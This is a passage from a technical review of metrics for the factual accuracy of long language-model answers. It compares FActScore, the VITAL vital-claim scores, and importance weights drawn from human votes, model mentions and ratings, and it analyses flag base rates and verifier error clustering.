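Nugget scores are also hard to interpret for individual answers, as Pradeep and colleagues found. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) confirms this for a program that writes nuggets as question-answer pairs, and attributes the difficulty to disagreement among people and models about which information is central to a topic.

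### What a precision score is meant to estimate

A defender of FActScore could reply that it works as designed. Min and colleagues define a model's score as an average over many prompts, and they say that their automatic version is "not perfect in individual judgments". If one claim in 22 is false, a precision of 95.5% is correct. Partial credit also distinguishes better answers from worse ones. Min and colleagues compare two biographies, one with two thirds of its claims supported and one with a tenth. A rule that required every claim to be supported would give both a zero.

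Gharsallah and colleagues provide evidence that scores based on claims track the amount of false information in an answer. They tested a metric from RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating systems that search before answering, which compares the claims in an answer with those in a reference answer. Across 500 answers with five levels of corruption, its average score fell steadily from 1 to about 0.2. Kendall's tau between corruption and score was −0.95, where −1 would mean that the score fell at every step. Models that judged the whole answer against the reference did worse, with values between −0.70 and −0.86. Gharsallah and colleagues also note that a corruption may leave the core fact untouched in wordy answers, where that fact is only a small part of the text.

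This defence works when people read the score as the share of claims that the evidence supports, but it fails when they use the score to decide which model gives better answers. Adding more questions does not solve this, because a larger sample reduces random variation but does not change the equal weights. If two models give equally long answers, and one always gets the main answer wrong while the other always gets a single detail wrong, they will tie on a thousand questions, just as the "nine" and Saturn answers tie on one.

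Min and colleagues recommend publishing a model's score together with its average number of claims and the share of questions it declines to answer. Amatya and colleagues, who call such scores proxies for factuality, make a similar recommendation. A reader who knows the number of claims can work out how many points one false claim lowers the score, but would still need to know which claims were false to tell whether the model had answered the question correctly.

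## Scoring only the vital claims

Wanner and colleagues propose leaving the less important claims out of the score. A language model labels each claim by its importance to the question, and the score then covers only the claims with the label "vital". If four of an answer's 22 claims are vital and one of those four is false, the score falls by 25 points instead of 4.5. Their four metrics, called VITAL, apply this idea to claims and to nuggets:

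Vital precision = supported vital claims / all vital claims in the answer

Vital recall = vital nuggets found in the answer / all vital nuggets for the question

Precision flag = 1 if at least one vital claim is unsupported, otherwise 0

Recall flag = 1 if the answer lacks at least one vital nugget, otherwise 0

Vital recall has the same formula as Vital Strict, which Pradeep and colleagues had already used. The flags are response-level metrics, so each gives the whole answer a single score. OpenAI's count of chatbot answers with a major error also treats each answer as a whole. Averaging a flag over many answers gives the percentage with a suspected key error, so lower is better.

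Suppose the number of planets is the only vital claim in the planet answers. The answer that says "nine" then has a vital precision of 0% and raises the precision flag. The answer that says "eight" but calls Saturn the largest planet has a vital precision of 100% and raises no flag. These two answers tied under claim-by-claim checking with equal weights.

### Labelling by relevance, regardless of truth

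GPT-4o receives the question and the list of claims from one answer. It ranks the claims from most to least important for that question and labels each one "vital" if it directly addresses the core of the question, "okay" if it provides useful support, or "less important" if it is background. This adds one model call per answer.

The prompt instructs GPT-4o to ignore whether a claim is true, because a later step checks that. Even a false claim should rank highly if it directly answers the question. Without this rule, GPT-4o might rank "there are nine planets" lower for being false, and the error would not count toward the vital score.

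The prompt also covers answers that contradict themselves. In its example, the claims that Washington, D.C. is the capital of Canada and that it is the capital of the United States are both vital. By the same rule, the altered answer about Geronimo should have at least two vital claims, one about the Sioux and one about the Chiricahua Apache. The false claim would then trigger the precision flag even though the answer also names the correct tribe.

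### The songwriter answers

Wanner and colleagues list the labels for all three answers about who wrote "I Wanna Dance with Somebody". The table also shows the scores those labels would produce if the verifier accepted every true claim.

| Version | Claims | Vital claims | Vital precision | Precision flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 22 | 2 | 100% | No |
| Missing | 13 | 0 | Undefined | No |
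| Wrong | 23 | 4 | 0% to 50% | Yes |

In the wrong version, two of the four vital claims name the false songwriters. The other two are that "the duo" wrote the song and that the duo wrote it specifically for Whitney Houston. These are also false if "the duo" means the false pair. A verifier that checks these last two claims on their own against a document about the real songwriters, George Merrill and Shannon Rubicam, might accept them, which would give a score of 50%. The flag fires whether or not the verifier accepts them.

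The labels also shift between the normal and wrong versions, as they did between the normal and missing ones. The claim that the duo wrote the song for Houston is labeled "okay" in the normal answer but vital in the wrong one, although the edit changed only the names. A change in vital precision can therefore come partly from which claims are counted. The effect on the average is probably small, since single-answer responses have 4.3 vital claims in the normal version and 4.6 in the wrong one.

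### Answers with no vital claims

The missing version has no vital claims, so its vital precision is zero divided by zero, and Wanner and colleagues give no rule for this case. Their definition of the precision flag still applies, but it is unhelpful here because an answer with no vital claims has no unsupported ones and therefore passes.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, address the same problem by reporting a second number. Their system deletes claims that score below a threshold and then checks whether the evidence supports all the remaining claims. An answer with no claims left counts as fully supported "by convention", so they also report the share of answers that keep at least one claim. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, the strictest setting left claims in only 17% of answers. The evidence fully supported 89% of those, but counting the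 empty answers as successes would raise the figure to about 98%.

Users of VITAL could likewise report how many answers contain a vital claim, or count an answer without one as a failure. That would catch the version of the song answer with the key information missing. It would probably not catch most omissions, because single-answer responses still have 3.6 vital claims on average after GPT-4o deletes the key information.

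### Results on VitalErrors

The table gives each metric's average as a percentage. For the two flags, a higher number means more answers appear to contain a key error.

| Metric | Questions | Normal | Missing | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital precision | Open-ended | 82.69 | 82.88 | 75.40 |
| Vital precision | Single-answer | 72.81 | 72.22 | 48.73 |
| Vital recall | Open-ended | 40.90 | 29.91 | 37.89 |
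| Vital recall | Single-answer | 52.44 | 27.45 | 36.70 |
| Precision flag | Open-ended | 52.70 | 45.48 | 73.79 |
| Precision flag | Single-answer | 45.03 | 42.17 | 89.53 |
| Recall flag | Open-ended | 87.22 | 91.18 | 88.58 |
| Recall flag | Single-answer | 54.30 | 68.10 | 68.47 |

For single-answer questions, falsifying the key fact lowers vital precision by 24 points, four times as much as it lowers FActScore. For open-ended questions, it lowers vital precision by 7 points and FActScore by 5. Deleting the key fact lowers vital recall by 25 points for single-answer questions and 11 for open-ended ones. Recall over all nuggets falls by 9 and 6 points, respectively.

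Most of the gain in precision comes from dividing by fewer claims. A normal single-answer response has 4.3 vital claims, each worth about 23 points, and the observed fall in score equals about one claim. An open-ended answer has 11.3 vital claims, each worth about 9 points, and the fall equals slightly less than one claim. FActScore also fell by the equivalent of one or two claims. VITAL uses the same verifier and is no better at detecting false statements, but it gives each one more weight.

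Vital precision is also lower than FActScore for the normal answers to single-answer questions, at 73% against 83%. These figures and the claim counts imply that the verifier rejected about 27% of vital claims but only 15% of the others. GPT-4o may have got some of the answers wrong, or verifiers may be less reliable on claims that directly answer the question, as Niwa and colleagues found for all six models they tested. For open-ended questions, the two rejection rates are almost the same, at 17% and 16%.

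### What a flag is worth when key errors are rare

Wanner and colleagues conclude that the response-level metrics capture key errors best. The precision flag fires on nearly 90% of single-answer responses with a falsified key fact, but also on 45% of the unaltered responses.

The usefulness of a flag depends on how common key errors are. Let p be the share of answers with a key error, d the rate at which the flag fires on those answers, and a the rate at which it fires on sound ones. The share of flagged answers that contain a key error is

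p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × a)

Suppose that one answer in ten has a key error and that every flag on an unedited answer is a false alarm. Of 1,000 single-answer responses, 100 would have a key error, and 90 of those would be flagged. So would 405 of the other 900. Only 90 of the 495 flagged responses, or 18%, would contain a key error. The figure would be higher in VitalErrors, at 67%, only because the dataset has one wrong version for every normal one.

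The same calculation gives lower figures for the other flags. The last column shows paired AUROC, which Farrow and colleagues applied to medical answers. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a yes-or-no flag, paired AUROC equals one half plus half the difference between the two flag rates, so the published averages are enough to calculate it.

| Flag | Questions | Planted error | Flagged answers with a key error, if one in ten has one | Paired AUROC |
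|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Single-answer | Wrong | 18% | 0.72 |
| Precision | Open-ended | Wrong | 13% | 0.61 |
| Recall | Single-answer | Missing | 12% | 0.57 |
| Recall | Open-ended | Missing | 10% | 0.52 |

The recall flag for open-ended questions is almost worthless by this standard. About one in ten flagged answers has a key error, which is roughly the rate among all answers.

The absence of a precision flag is more informative. In the single-answer example, 505 responses are not flagged, and about 10 of them (2%) contain a key error, compared with 10% of all responses. The flag could therefore help select responses that need no further checking, but half of all responses would still go to a reviewer.

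### Real errors among the flagged answers

Some flags on unedited answers must mark real errors, because GPT-4o gets some questions wrong. In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o questions from two of the datasets in VitalErrors without giving it any documents. It answered 90.7% of the TriviaQA questions correctly and 66.7% of those from Natural Questions. The average error rate is about 21%, although some answers marked wrong may be correct but worded differently from the reference.

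Suppose a fifth of the normal single-answer responses contain a key error and the flag catches 89.5% of them, the same share as for planted errors. Real errors would then account for 17.9 points of the 45.0% flag rate, or 40% of the flags. The false alarm rate on sound responses would be 34% instead of 45%. If one answer in ten had a key error, 23% of flagged answers would contain one, up from 18%. If real errors are harder to detect than planted ones, fewer of the flags are correct and the 23% falls back towards 18%.

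Zhao and colleagues' study of answer length provides direct evidence that FActScore rejects many true claims. Three annotators with full internet access checked 786 claims from biographies, and FActScore agreed with the majority verdict on only 70% of them, mainly because it consults a single Wikipedia page. For example, it rejected the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the claim came from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, whose page does not mention it. A method that also searched Google whenever Wikipedia offered no support agreed with the annotators on 89% of claims. VitalErrors also limits the evidence to documents supplied with each question, so a wider search could remove some of its false alarms.

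### How claim-level mistakes add up

Even a fairly accurate verifier can produce many false alarms when one rejection is enough to flag an answer. Suppose an answer has n vital claims, all true, and the verifier wrongly rejects each with probability f. The chance that it accepts a given claim is 1 − f. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts all n claims is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of a false alarm is

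1 − (1 − f)^n

The table shows the result for answers with 4 and 11 vital claims, close to the averages for the two kinds of question.

| Chance of rejecting a true claim | False alarms, 4 vital claims | False alarms, 11 vital claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 5% | 19% | 43% |
| 10% | 34% | 69% |
| 15% | 48% | 83% |

To keep false alarms below 5%, the verifier could wrongly reject at most about 1.3% of true claims when answers have 4 vital claims, and less than 0.5% when they have 11.

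The VitalErrors averages show that independence is a poor assumption here. The formula applies to all rejections, whether right or wrong. In normal single-answer responses, which have 4.3 vital claims on average, the verifier rejected 27% of the vital claims. If those rejections were independent, about 75% of the responses would be flagged, but only 45% were. For open-ended answers, the formula predicts 88%, but the observed rate was 53%. Rejections must therefore be concentrated in fewer answers than they would be by chance.

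Part of the gap arises because the number of vital claims varies between answers. A 27% rejection rate would flag 76% of answers if each had the average of 4.5 vital claims, but 60% if half had one and half had eight. Answers with no vital claims are never flagged.

Claims in the same answer also tend to be rejected together. The claims about Merrill and Rubicam depend on the same fact, so a document that omits the songwriters supports neither. Questions differ in difficulty too. If half the questions had complete documents and the verifier rejected none of their claims, while the other half had poor documents and it rejected 54%, the overall rejection rate would still be 27%. With four vital claims per answer, the flag would fire on 48% of answers, close to the observed 45%, even if rejections within each half were independent.

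Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence that differences between answers matter more than one error leading to the next. Within GPT-4o biographies, the correlation between one claim being unsupported and the next being unsupported was only about 0.1, and it disappeared for claims further apart. They measured this against each answer's own average, so the result does not rule out large differences between answers.

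A similar pattern appears in automatic marking of mathematics. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied the mistakes of a program that marked a small language model's answers, with eight answers to each problem. Across 24,998 groups of eight, the correlation between marking mistakes in the same group was 0.53. Eight marks with that correlation carry as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7, independent ones. Xin notes that the cause could be a shared answer format or the difficulty of the problem, and does not separate the two. Repeated answers to one problem differ from separate claims in one answer, so the 0.53 figure does not carry over to VITAL.

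Because of this clustering, a claim-level error rate is not enough to predict how often a response-level flag will be wrong. Rehman and Yeh avoid the problem by calibrating on whole answers. For each of 30 questions, they record the highest relevance score of any unsupported claim in the answer, then set the deletion threshold from those 30 scores. Each answer contributes one score, so the method does not require its claims to be independent. The equivalent for VITAL would be to run the flag on answers people had confirmed to be correct and count how often it fired.

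### Why open-ended questions are harder

VITAL works less well on open-ended questions, partly because they have no single key fact, so GPT-4o labels many claims as vital. One false claim among 11 lowers vital precision only slightly, and the verifier may wrongly mark any of the other 10 as false.

Some flags on the wrong versions may also be unrelated to the planted error. If other vital claims trigger the flag as often as they do in normal answers, independently of the edit, then the planted error itself triggers it 81% of the time for single-answer questions and 45% of the time for open-ended ones. These estimates are rough, because an edit may falsify a claim that the verifier had already rejected. But they suggest that more than half of the planted errors in open-ended answers do not register as a new unsupported vital claim. The verifier may have accepted the false claim, or GPT-4o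 may have labelled it as less than vital.

The share of answers flagged for recall has even less room to rise, because 87% of normal answers are already flagged. An open-ended question has 9.8 vital nuggets on average, and a normal paragraph covers about four of them, so most normal answers lack at least one. Deleting the key information increases the flagged share by only 4 points.

### Why omissions stay hard to see

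Restricting precision to vital claims does not help it detect omissions, since a deleted claim cannot be checked. Vital precision is almost identical for the normal and missing versions. The precision flag fires less often on the missing versions than on the normal ones (42% versus 45% for single-answer questions, and 45% versus 53% for open-ended ones), because a shorter answer gives the verifier fewer vital claims to reject.

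Vital recall responds to omissions, but the results for the recall flag are less clear. The flag fired on 68% of single-answer responses. It should have fired on almost all of them if GPT-4o had removed the answer from every missing version and the list of vital nuggets had always included that answer. In some of the responses it didn't flag, the key fact probably survives elsewhere in the text, as it does in the editing prompt's example about water vapour.

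The two recall figures for these responses are also inconsistent. The 32% that raise no flag should contain all their vital nuggets, which alone would make the average vital recall at least 32%, but the reported average is 27%. Some questions may have no vital nuggets, so their responses cannot be flagged and their recall is undefined. Alternatively, partly supported nuggets may be enough to avoid a flag but count as zero in the recall score. Wanner and colleagues do not explain which rule they used.

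Language models are also poor at detecting gaps. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether they can identify text removed from a document, and finds that this is harder when less is missing. VitalErrors tests whether metrics detect the loss of one important fact, which puts it at the harder end. Models did much better in *AbsenceBench* when a placeholder marked each gap. A nugget list helps in a similar way because it specifies which fact to look for, but only if it contains the right fact.

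### Linear decay

In an appendix, Wanner and colleagues also test a score that keeps every claim but gives less weight to lower-ranked ones. The weight falls linearly, which assumes that each claim is strictly more important than the one below it. They call this a strong assumption that is usually false. In the song answer, for example, Merrill and Rubicam are equally important, but whichever name is ranked lower would count for less.

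Linear weights also have a limited effect on long answers. In the simplest version, the top claim of n has weight n, the next n − 1, and so on down to 1. The top claim's share of the total is then 2 / (n + 1), which is always less than twice the 1 / n it would have under equal weights. If the number of planets ranks first among 22 claims, answering "nine" lowers the score by 8.7 points instead of 4.5. Vital precision would fall by 100 points if the number were the only vital claim, or by 25 if there were three others.

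In the appendix results, linear weighting separates the three versions of an answer less strongly than the response-level flags do. Wanner and colleagues leave the weights open, writing that the weights would have to reflect what users care about and might depend on the type of question. Jafari and colleagues base their weights on ratings of each fact's relevance and salience.

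## Where importance weights come from

In VITAL, one language model decides with a single prompt which claims matter. Other researchers have had several people vote on each fact, counted how many reference answers mention it, or asked a model to rate it from 1 to 5. These methods start from a list of facts that a good answer could contain and give each fact a weight. They then calculate recall from the weights:

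Weighted recall = total weight of the listed facts that the answer contains / total weight of all listed facts

Weighted recall equals ordinary recall when every fact has the same weight, and vital recall when vital facts have a weight of 1 and the rest have 0.

### Votes by human assessors

The TREC question-answering tracks of 2003 to 2005 counted only the nuggets that one assessor had labelled vital, which Lin and Demner-Fushman found too coarse. Ten of the 189 questions had only one vital nugget. For the question about the F-16 fighter jet, that nugget was the 1974 date of the first aircraft, so a system that omitted the date scored zero regardless of what else it reported. The median score across all systems was zero on 107 of the questions.

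Their solution adapts the pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004 for grading summaries. In that method, several people write summaries, and a fact that appears in more of them gets a higher weight. Lin and Demner-Fushman skipped the writing. They gave nine people the existing nugget lists and asked for a quick "vital" or "okay" on each nugget, without any documents to consult. With the original assessor's label, that made ten votes per nugget:

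weight = votes for "vital" / highest number of such votes for any nugget on the list

For AARP, an American organisation for older people, the nugget that it is the largest seniors' organisation had the highest weight, 1.0. The minimum age of 50 had a weight of 0.9, the 30 million members 0.8, and its status as the largest dues-paying organisation 0.7. No other nugget had a weight above 0.2. The original assessor had labelled the same four nuggets as vital.

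Pooling votes made the results depend less on who did the labelling. System rankings based on one person's labels had an average Kendall's tau of 0.88 to 0.92 with the official rankings, depending on the year, and 0.93 to 0.94 with the rankings from pooled votes. The pooled figure is slightly inflated because the pool included that person's own votes. Most of the gain came from adding a second assessor, but Lin and Demner-Fushman still recommend about five because the extra votes reduce the number of questions with a median score of zero.

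NIST tried the method in 2006. *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* (Dang and Lin, 2007) lists the votes on one question, about the wedding of Britain's Prince Edward. Eight people supplied nine sets of labels, because the original assessor labelled the list twice.

| Nugget | "Vital" votes out of 9 |
|---|---|
| The wedding took place at St George's Chapel, Windsor | 6 |
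| The Queen gave the couple the Wessex titles | 4 |
| The couple had a long courtship | 3 |
| The Queen was delighted with the match | 3 |
| All his siblings' marriages ended in divorce | 2 |
| Edward had Prince William look more cheerful in a photo | 0 |

The original assessor marked the courtship vital the first time and okay the second. Another assessor's only vital nugget was the Queen's delight, which the original assessor never chose. An answer that mentioned only the chapel would have a vital recall of 100% under one set of labels and 0% under three others. Its weighted recall would be 6/18, or 33%.

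Dang and Lin acknowledge that this 33% describes "a mythical average user" and may not match how well the answer serves any one person. They propose scoring the answer separately against each assessor's labels and then averaging the scores, which gives 35% in the wedding example. The two methods also gave almost identical results across the whole track, but the separate scores show how much the assessors disagree.

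Such disagreements largely cancel out over many questions. In the 2006 track, scores based on pooled votes and scores based on one assessor's labels had a correlation of 0.987 when each system's scores were averaged over the 75 questions, and 0.870 on individual questions.

### Mentions by reference models

Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MAD-Fact*, use language models in place of the people who write reference summaries. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus each answer the question, and a program splits their answers into claims and merges the duplicates. A claim that all three models make has a weight of 4, a claim from two of them has 3, and a claim from only one has 2. Ning and colleagues apply these weights to recall and also to precision:

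Weighted precision = total weight of the answer's true claims / total weight of all its claims

Their example resembles the planet answers. On a question about China's largest ethnic minority and its culture, one answer correctly names the Zhuang but understates their number, and another names the Han, who are China's majority. Both answers have an ordinary precision of 75%. Weighted recall should be clearly lower for the second answer, because its true claims are about the Han and would match few of the reference claims.

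Ning and colleagues scored nine models on 250 questions from LongFact and 250 from LongHalluQA, their own Chinese question set. On LongFact, weighted precision ranged from 76% (QwQ-32B) to 91% (GPT-3.5 Turbo), and weighted recall ranged from 25% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 45%. GPT-4 Turbo had the best combined score on LongFact, 0.569. On LongHalluQA, QwQ-32B led with 0.592 and GPT-4 Turbo came fifth with 0.452. The paper does not give unweighted scores, so the effect of the weights on these rankings is unknown.

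Their check against human opinion has the same gap. Two people rated the models' answers to 50 LongFact questions, and the ratings correlated with the weighted scores at 0.701 (p = 0.036). That p-value is consistent with using one data point for each of the nine models, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.93. The result somewhat supports the scoring procedure as a whole, but equal weights might have done just as well.

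### Ratings of relevance and salience

Jafari and colleagues take their reference facts from retrieved documents. A language model then gives each fact two ratings from 1 to 5, one for its relevance to the question and one for its salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The weight combines them:

weight = α × (relevance − 1) / 4 + β × (salience − 1) / 4

With α and β both set to 1, weights range from 0 to 2. The relevance and salience ratings overlap more than their definitions suggest. The paper defines salience relative to the topic, but in the prompt it is a sentence's importance "for answering the query among all the sentences provided", which is close to relevance.

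The team tested six models on 183 biography prompts, 200 LongFact prompts and 200 prompts from LongForm, a set of writing tasks based on existing documents. They report that models do substantially better on precision than on recall, but their main results, which weight all facts equally, support this for only two of the three datasets. The table gives precision / recall in per cent.

| Model | Biographies | LongFact | LongForm |
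|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 / 5.0 | 35.9 / 30.3 | 22.7 / 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0 / 9.9 | 34.4 / 31.8 | 27.7 / 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.3 / 3.0 | 36.5 / 34.7 | 20.1 / 4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9 / 4.8 | 35.5 / 37.9 | 20.7 / 6.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3 / 9.1 | 38.6 / 42.6 | 33.4 / 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1 / 10.9 | 28.6 / 44.4 | 24.5 / 8.3 |
| Average | 10.9 / 7.1 | 34.9 / 37.0 | 24.9 / 6.7 |

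On LongFact, recall is higher than precision for three of the six models and on average. Jafari and colleagues write that GPT-4o mini had the lowest precision on LongFact, but their table shows it had the highest.

The biography scores are far too low to be estimates of how much of the text is true. In 2023, Min and colleagues found that 58.3% of ChatGPT's claims about the same 183 people were supported, and newer models are unlikely to have fallen to 14% or less. The scores are probably low because Jafari and colleagues check claims only against the material their search retrieved. That material yielded an average of 11.4 reference facts per person, while the models wrote 28 to 38 claims, so many true claims would have had no support in it. Unsupported claims were the largest category for every model, ahead of supported and contradicted claims.

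Recall is also a problem because the model that extracts the reference facts is prompted to find "something unusual about the topic" and to avoid general statements. An ordinary biography may omit such facts and still be good. On average, the best model covered only slightly more than one of the 11.4 facts.

Jafari and colleagues ranked the facts by importance weight and measured recall for the top fact, the top five and the full list. They conclude that models cover a few of the most important facts fairly well but are less reliable on the full set. Ranking by salience alone did about as well as the combined weight for the top fact, while relevance mattered more for longer lists. They recommend the combined weight partly because it gave the most robust recall. But a ranking can give models higher scores without better reflecting what readers need, and the paper includes no comparison with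 human ratings.

### One short answer under four schemes

The planets question shows how much these methods can differ. Suppose its reference list has five facts with the weights below, which are invented but plausible. The relevance and salience ratings are in brackets.

| Fact | Equal weights | Votes of ten people | Mentions by three models | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are eight planets | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 2.00 (5, 5) |
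| Jupiter is the largest | 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.75 (2, 3) |
| Mercury is closest to the Sun | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.50 (2, 2) |
| Neptune is farthest from the Sun | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.50 (2, 2) |
| Saturn has rings | 1 | 0.0 | 2 | 0.25 (2, 1) |

One answer gives every fact except the number of planets, and another gives every fact except Saturn's rings. Their recall is as follows.

| Answer | Equal weights | Votes | Mentions | Ratings |
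|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the number | 80% | 29% | 75% | 50% |
| Omits the rings | 80% | 100% | 88% | 94% |

Votes separate the two answers by 71 points, ratings by 44 and mentions by about 13. Mentions do poorly because all three models would probably mention Jupiter, so it gets the same weight as the number of planets. Even in the best case, where only the central fact appears in all three answers and every other fact appears in one, the central fact weighs twice as much as a minor one. That gives it the same share of the total weight as the linear decay that Wanner and colleagues tested.

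An answer that says "nine" has the same recall as one that omits the number, but its weighted precision depends on the weight of a false claim that appears on no reference list. Jafari and colleagues avoid the issue by leaving precision unweighted, so the answer scores 80% if its other four claims are true. Ning and colleagues weight precision, but their formulas do not specify how to treat a claim that matches none of the reference claims. If "nine" gets the weight of the fact it replaces, precision is 12/16, or 75%. If it gets the lowest weight, 2, precision is 12/14, or 86%. If it gets no weight, precision is 100%.

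In the last two cases, the key error lowers the score less than it would with equal weights. VITAL avoids this problem because it labels the answer's own claims by importance, regardless of whether they are true.

### Agreement between models and people

Whether a model can take over the labelling depends on how often it would choose the same vital facts as people. The TREC evaluations provide indirect evidence. In 2024, Pradeep and colleagues compared nuggets from GPT-4o with nuggets from NIST assessors. For 36 questions, the assessors edited a draft list from GPT-4o that had no importance labels, then labelled 61.1% of their nuggets as vital, while GPT-4o labelled 66.2% of its own as vital. For another 20 questions, the assessors wrote their lists from scratch and labelled 59.0% as vital, compared with 70.3% for GPT-4o.

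GPT-4o therefore applied the label somewhat more often, but similar totals are weak evidence of agreement on individual nuggets. If both had labelled the same list for the 36 questions, they could have agreed on anywhere from 27% to 95% of the labels and still produced these shares. Labelling at random in the same proportions would produce about 54% agreement. The actual lists also differed, which makes a direct comparison difficult. On African rulers and the triangular trade, GPT-4o listed waging wars to capture slaves as "vital", while the edited list had the sale of war captives as "okay".

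Fully automatic system rankings agreed slightly less with assessors' rankings when scores counted only vital nuggets. When assessors wrote the nuggets themselves and matched them to answers, tau was 0.727 for vital nuggets and 0.758 for all nuggets. With edited nugget lists, the values were 0.887 and 0.901. The lower agreement could come from differences in labelling or from the extra noise of using fewer nuggets.

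The choice of nuggets and labels has a larger effect on rankings of answers to the same question. Average agreement for vital nuggets rose from 0.490 to 0.662 when the program used the assessors' edited nuggets and labels and did only the matching itself. Assessors took about an hour per question to edit a list and about two and a half hours to write one. Since the same list serves for every answer to a question, working on it may be a good use of limited human time.

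The 2025 track replaced short queries with requests of two or three sentences. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that four models proposed nuggets, GPT-4.1 merged them, and assessors could then rewrite nuggets and change their importance. One request asked about the impact of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business. The sample nuggets mark as vital that events such as the Olympics foster national pride, but not that sport fosters social cohesion and community identity. It is hard to see why only the first is essential to that request.

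The edited labels from 2025 would also be a weaker test of agreement than those from 2024, because an assessor who starts from a model's label may keep it out of convenience, even if they would have chosen a different one on a blank list.

A model cannot agree closely with every assessor if the assessors disagree with one another, so agreement between models and people should be compared with agreement among people. The published votes allow a rough calculation for two lists. On the AARP nuggets, two randomly chosen assessors would give the same label between 72% and 78% of the time, depending on whether the top nugget had nine votes or ten, compared with a little over 50% by chance. On the Prince Edward nuggets, two sets of labels would match 59% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. Seven earlier questions had already covered facts such as whom he married, and this question asked for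 other interesting facts, so the most obvious candidates for "vital" were gone.

### Frequency, shared blind spots and the person asking

Wanner and colleagues describe the weights from human votes as based on "annotator popularity", which can differ from importance. A rare but dangerous side effect of a drug might appear in only one of three reference answers and so have half the weight of the drug's year of approval. *DoGMaTiQ* similarly ranks nuggets by how many documents mention them, and it acknowledges that an essential nugget may appear in only a few.

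This criticism applies less to votes than to mentions. An assessor who marks a fact as vital has judged its importance, although ten assessors without medical training might all overlook the side effect. Mentions in human summaries also reflect importance to some extent, because a person writing a summary has to leave most of the material out. A language model's long answer doesn't have to be as selective, so its mentions may depend more on how common a fact is in the training data than on how much the reader needs it.

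The reference models may also share gaps. If all three omit a fact, MAD-Fact gives it no weight, and if all three make the same mistake, the false claim gets the highest weight. Using models from different companies helps only when their errors differ. Ning and colleagues tried such a mix for their fact-checking step, replacing three copies of GPT-4o mini with models from three companies. The mix was slightly worse at identifying false claims on all four datasets, and they found that its models misled each other more often.

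A related problem arises when a model writes the nuggets and a similar model writes the answers. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) points out that a competent system can reproduce or approximate nuggets that came from a language model. A high score may show that the two models rate the same things as important, which need not be what a reader wants to know. To study the effect, *Insider Knowledge* uses a 2024 TREC pilot for which people wrote all the nuggets without help from a language model. Writing nuggets by hand avoids the circularity but gives up most of the savings from automation.

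Importance also depends on who is asking. Someone checking an obituary needs the dates in a biography to be right, while someone deciding which film to watch may not care about them. If both type the same words, a weighting based on the question alone can't distinguish them. Longer requests like those in the 2025 track help by stating more of what the user wants. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) has a human expert specify what an ideal answer must have, should have and should avoid. This makes the standard explicit and open to dispute, but it is still that expert's standard.

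An open request, such as one for a biography, may have no correct order of importance. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown) starts from the observation that summaries with different content can be equally good, and derives its weights from that variation. If people disagree about what matters in a person's life, their votes spread over many facts and the weights become more nearly equal. Equal weights are then a reasonable description of what readers want. A single set of vital and okay labels doesn't show whether people agree on what matters, as they would for the number of planets but might not for a biography.

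## GAMUT: a rubric for importance, order and relations

Votes, mentions and ratings all weight individual facts, but some serious errors are not in any individual fact. An answer can omit the condition a forecast depends on, reverse the order of two events or leave out a cause, and every short claim taken from it may still be true.

### Conditions lost in splitting

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe an answer that said the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE's extraction step reduced this to "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more", so the verifier had to judge a market forecast that the answer never made. The extracted claim could have been the same if the answer had wrongly said that the price would fall when jewellery demand doubled.

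To see how common this is, four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE's extractor took from answers to 14 user prompts. They marked 12.7% of the claims as incomplete. About half of those omitted a condition, 38% contained an ambiguous reference, and 6% left out one side of a comparison. The extractor also dropped an average of 1.24 statements about cause or timing per answer. The sample is small, with about 57 incomplete claims.

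VeriFact adds a repair step to SAFE. Before the search for evidence, three language models flag incomplete claims and missing relations, and a model then rewrites or adds claims. On answers chosen because SAFE's extractor did badly on them, 22.5% of VeriFact's claims were incomplete, compared with 56.7% of SAFE's. GPT-4o judged which claims were incomplete, and it is also one of the three models that flag problems for VeriFact, which could favour VeriFact. In a version of VeriFact without GPT-4o, 26.3% of claims were incomplete, so any such advantage is probably small.

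When people completed the claims by hand, 24.9% received a different verdict. Fewer were supported and more were contradicted, so lost context had made the answers look more accurate than they were. If that rate and the 12.7% both hold for ordinary answers, about 3% of claims get a wrong verdict for this reason, or less than one claim in an average answer. With equal weights, such an error would barely change the score, even if the lost condition were the main point of the answer.

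Other methods try to keep the context attached. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a model lists causal, temporal and conditional relationships before splitting a sentence into claims. *TriQua* stores a claim as a core statement with qualifiers. It divides "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" into one statement and two qualifiers and counts each as a unit, so a claim with the wrong year loses a third of the credit. That is reasonable for a population figure. But the same rule could give the gold forecast half credit for the price fall even if the condition was wrong, which would make the forecast false.

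Liu and colleagues also built FactRBench, a set of 1,096 prompts from chatbot users and Reddit, with reference facts for measuring recall. In one prompt, a user asked why English was not the official language of the United States (it became official in 2025). Llama 3.1 70B replied that the country had no official language at the federal level, but didn't explain why. The reply still scored 100% on precision and 33.7% on recall.

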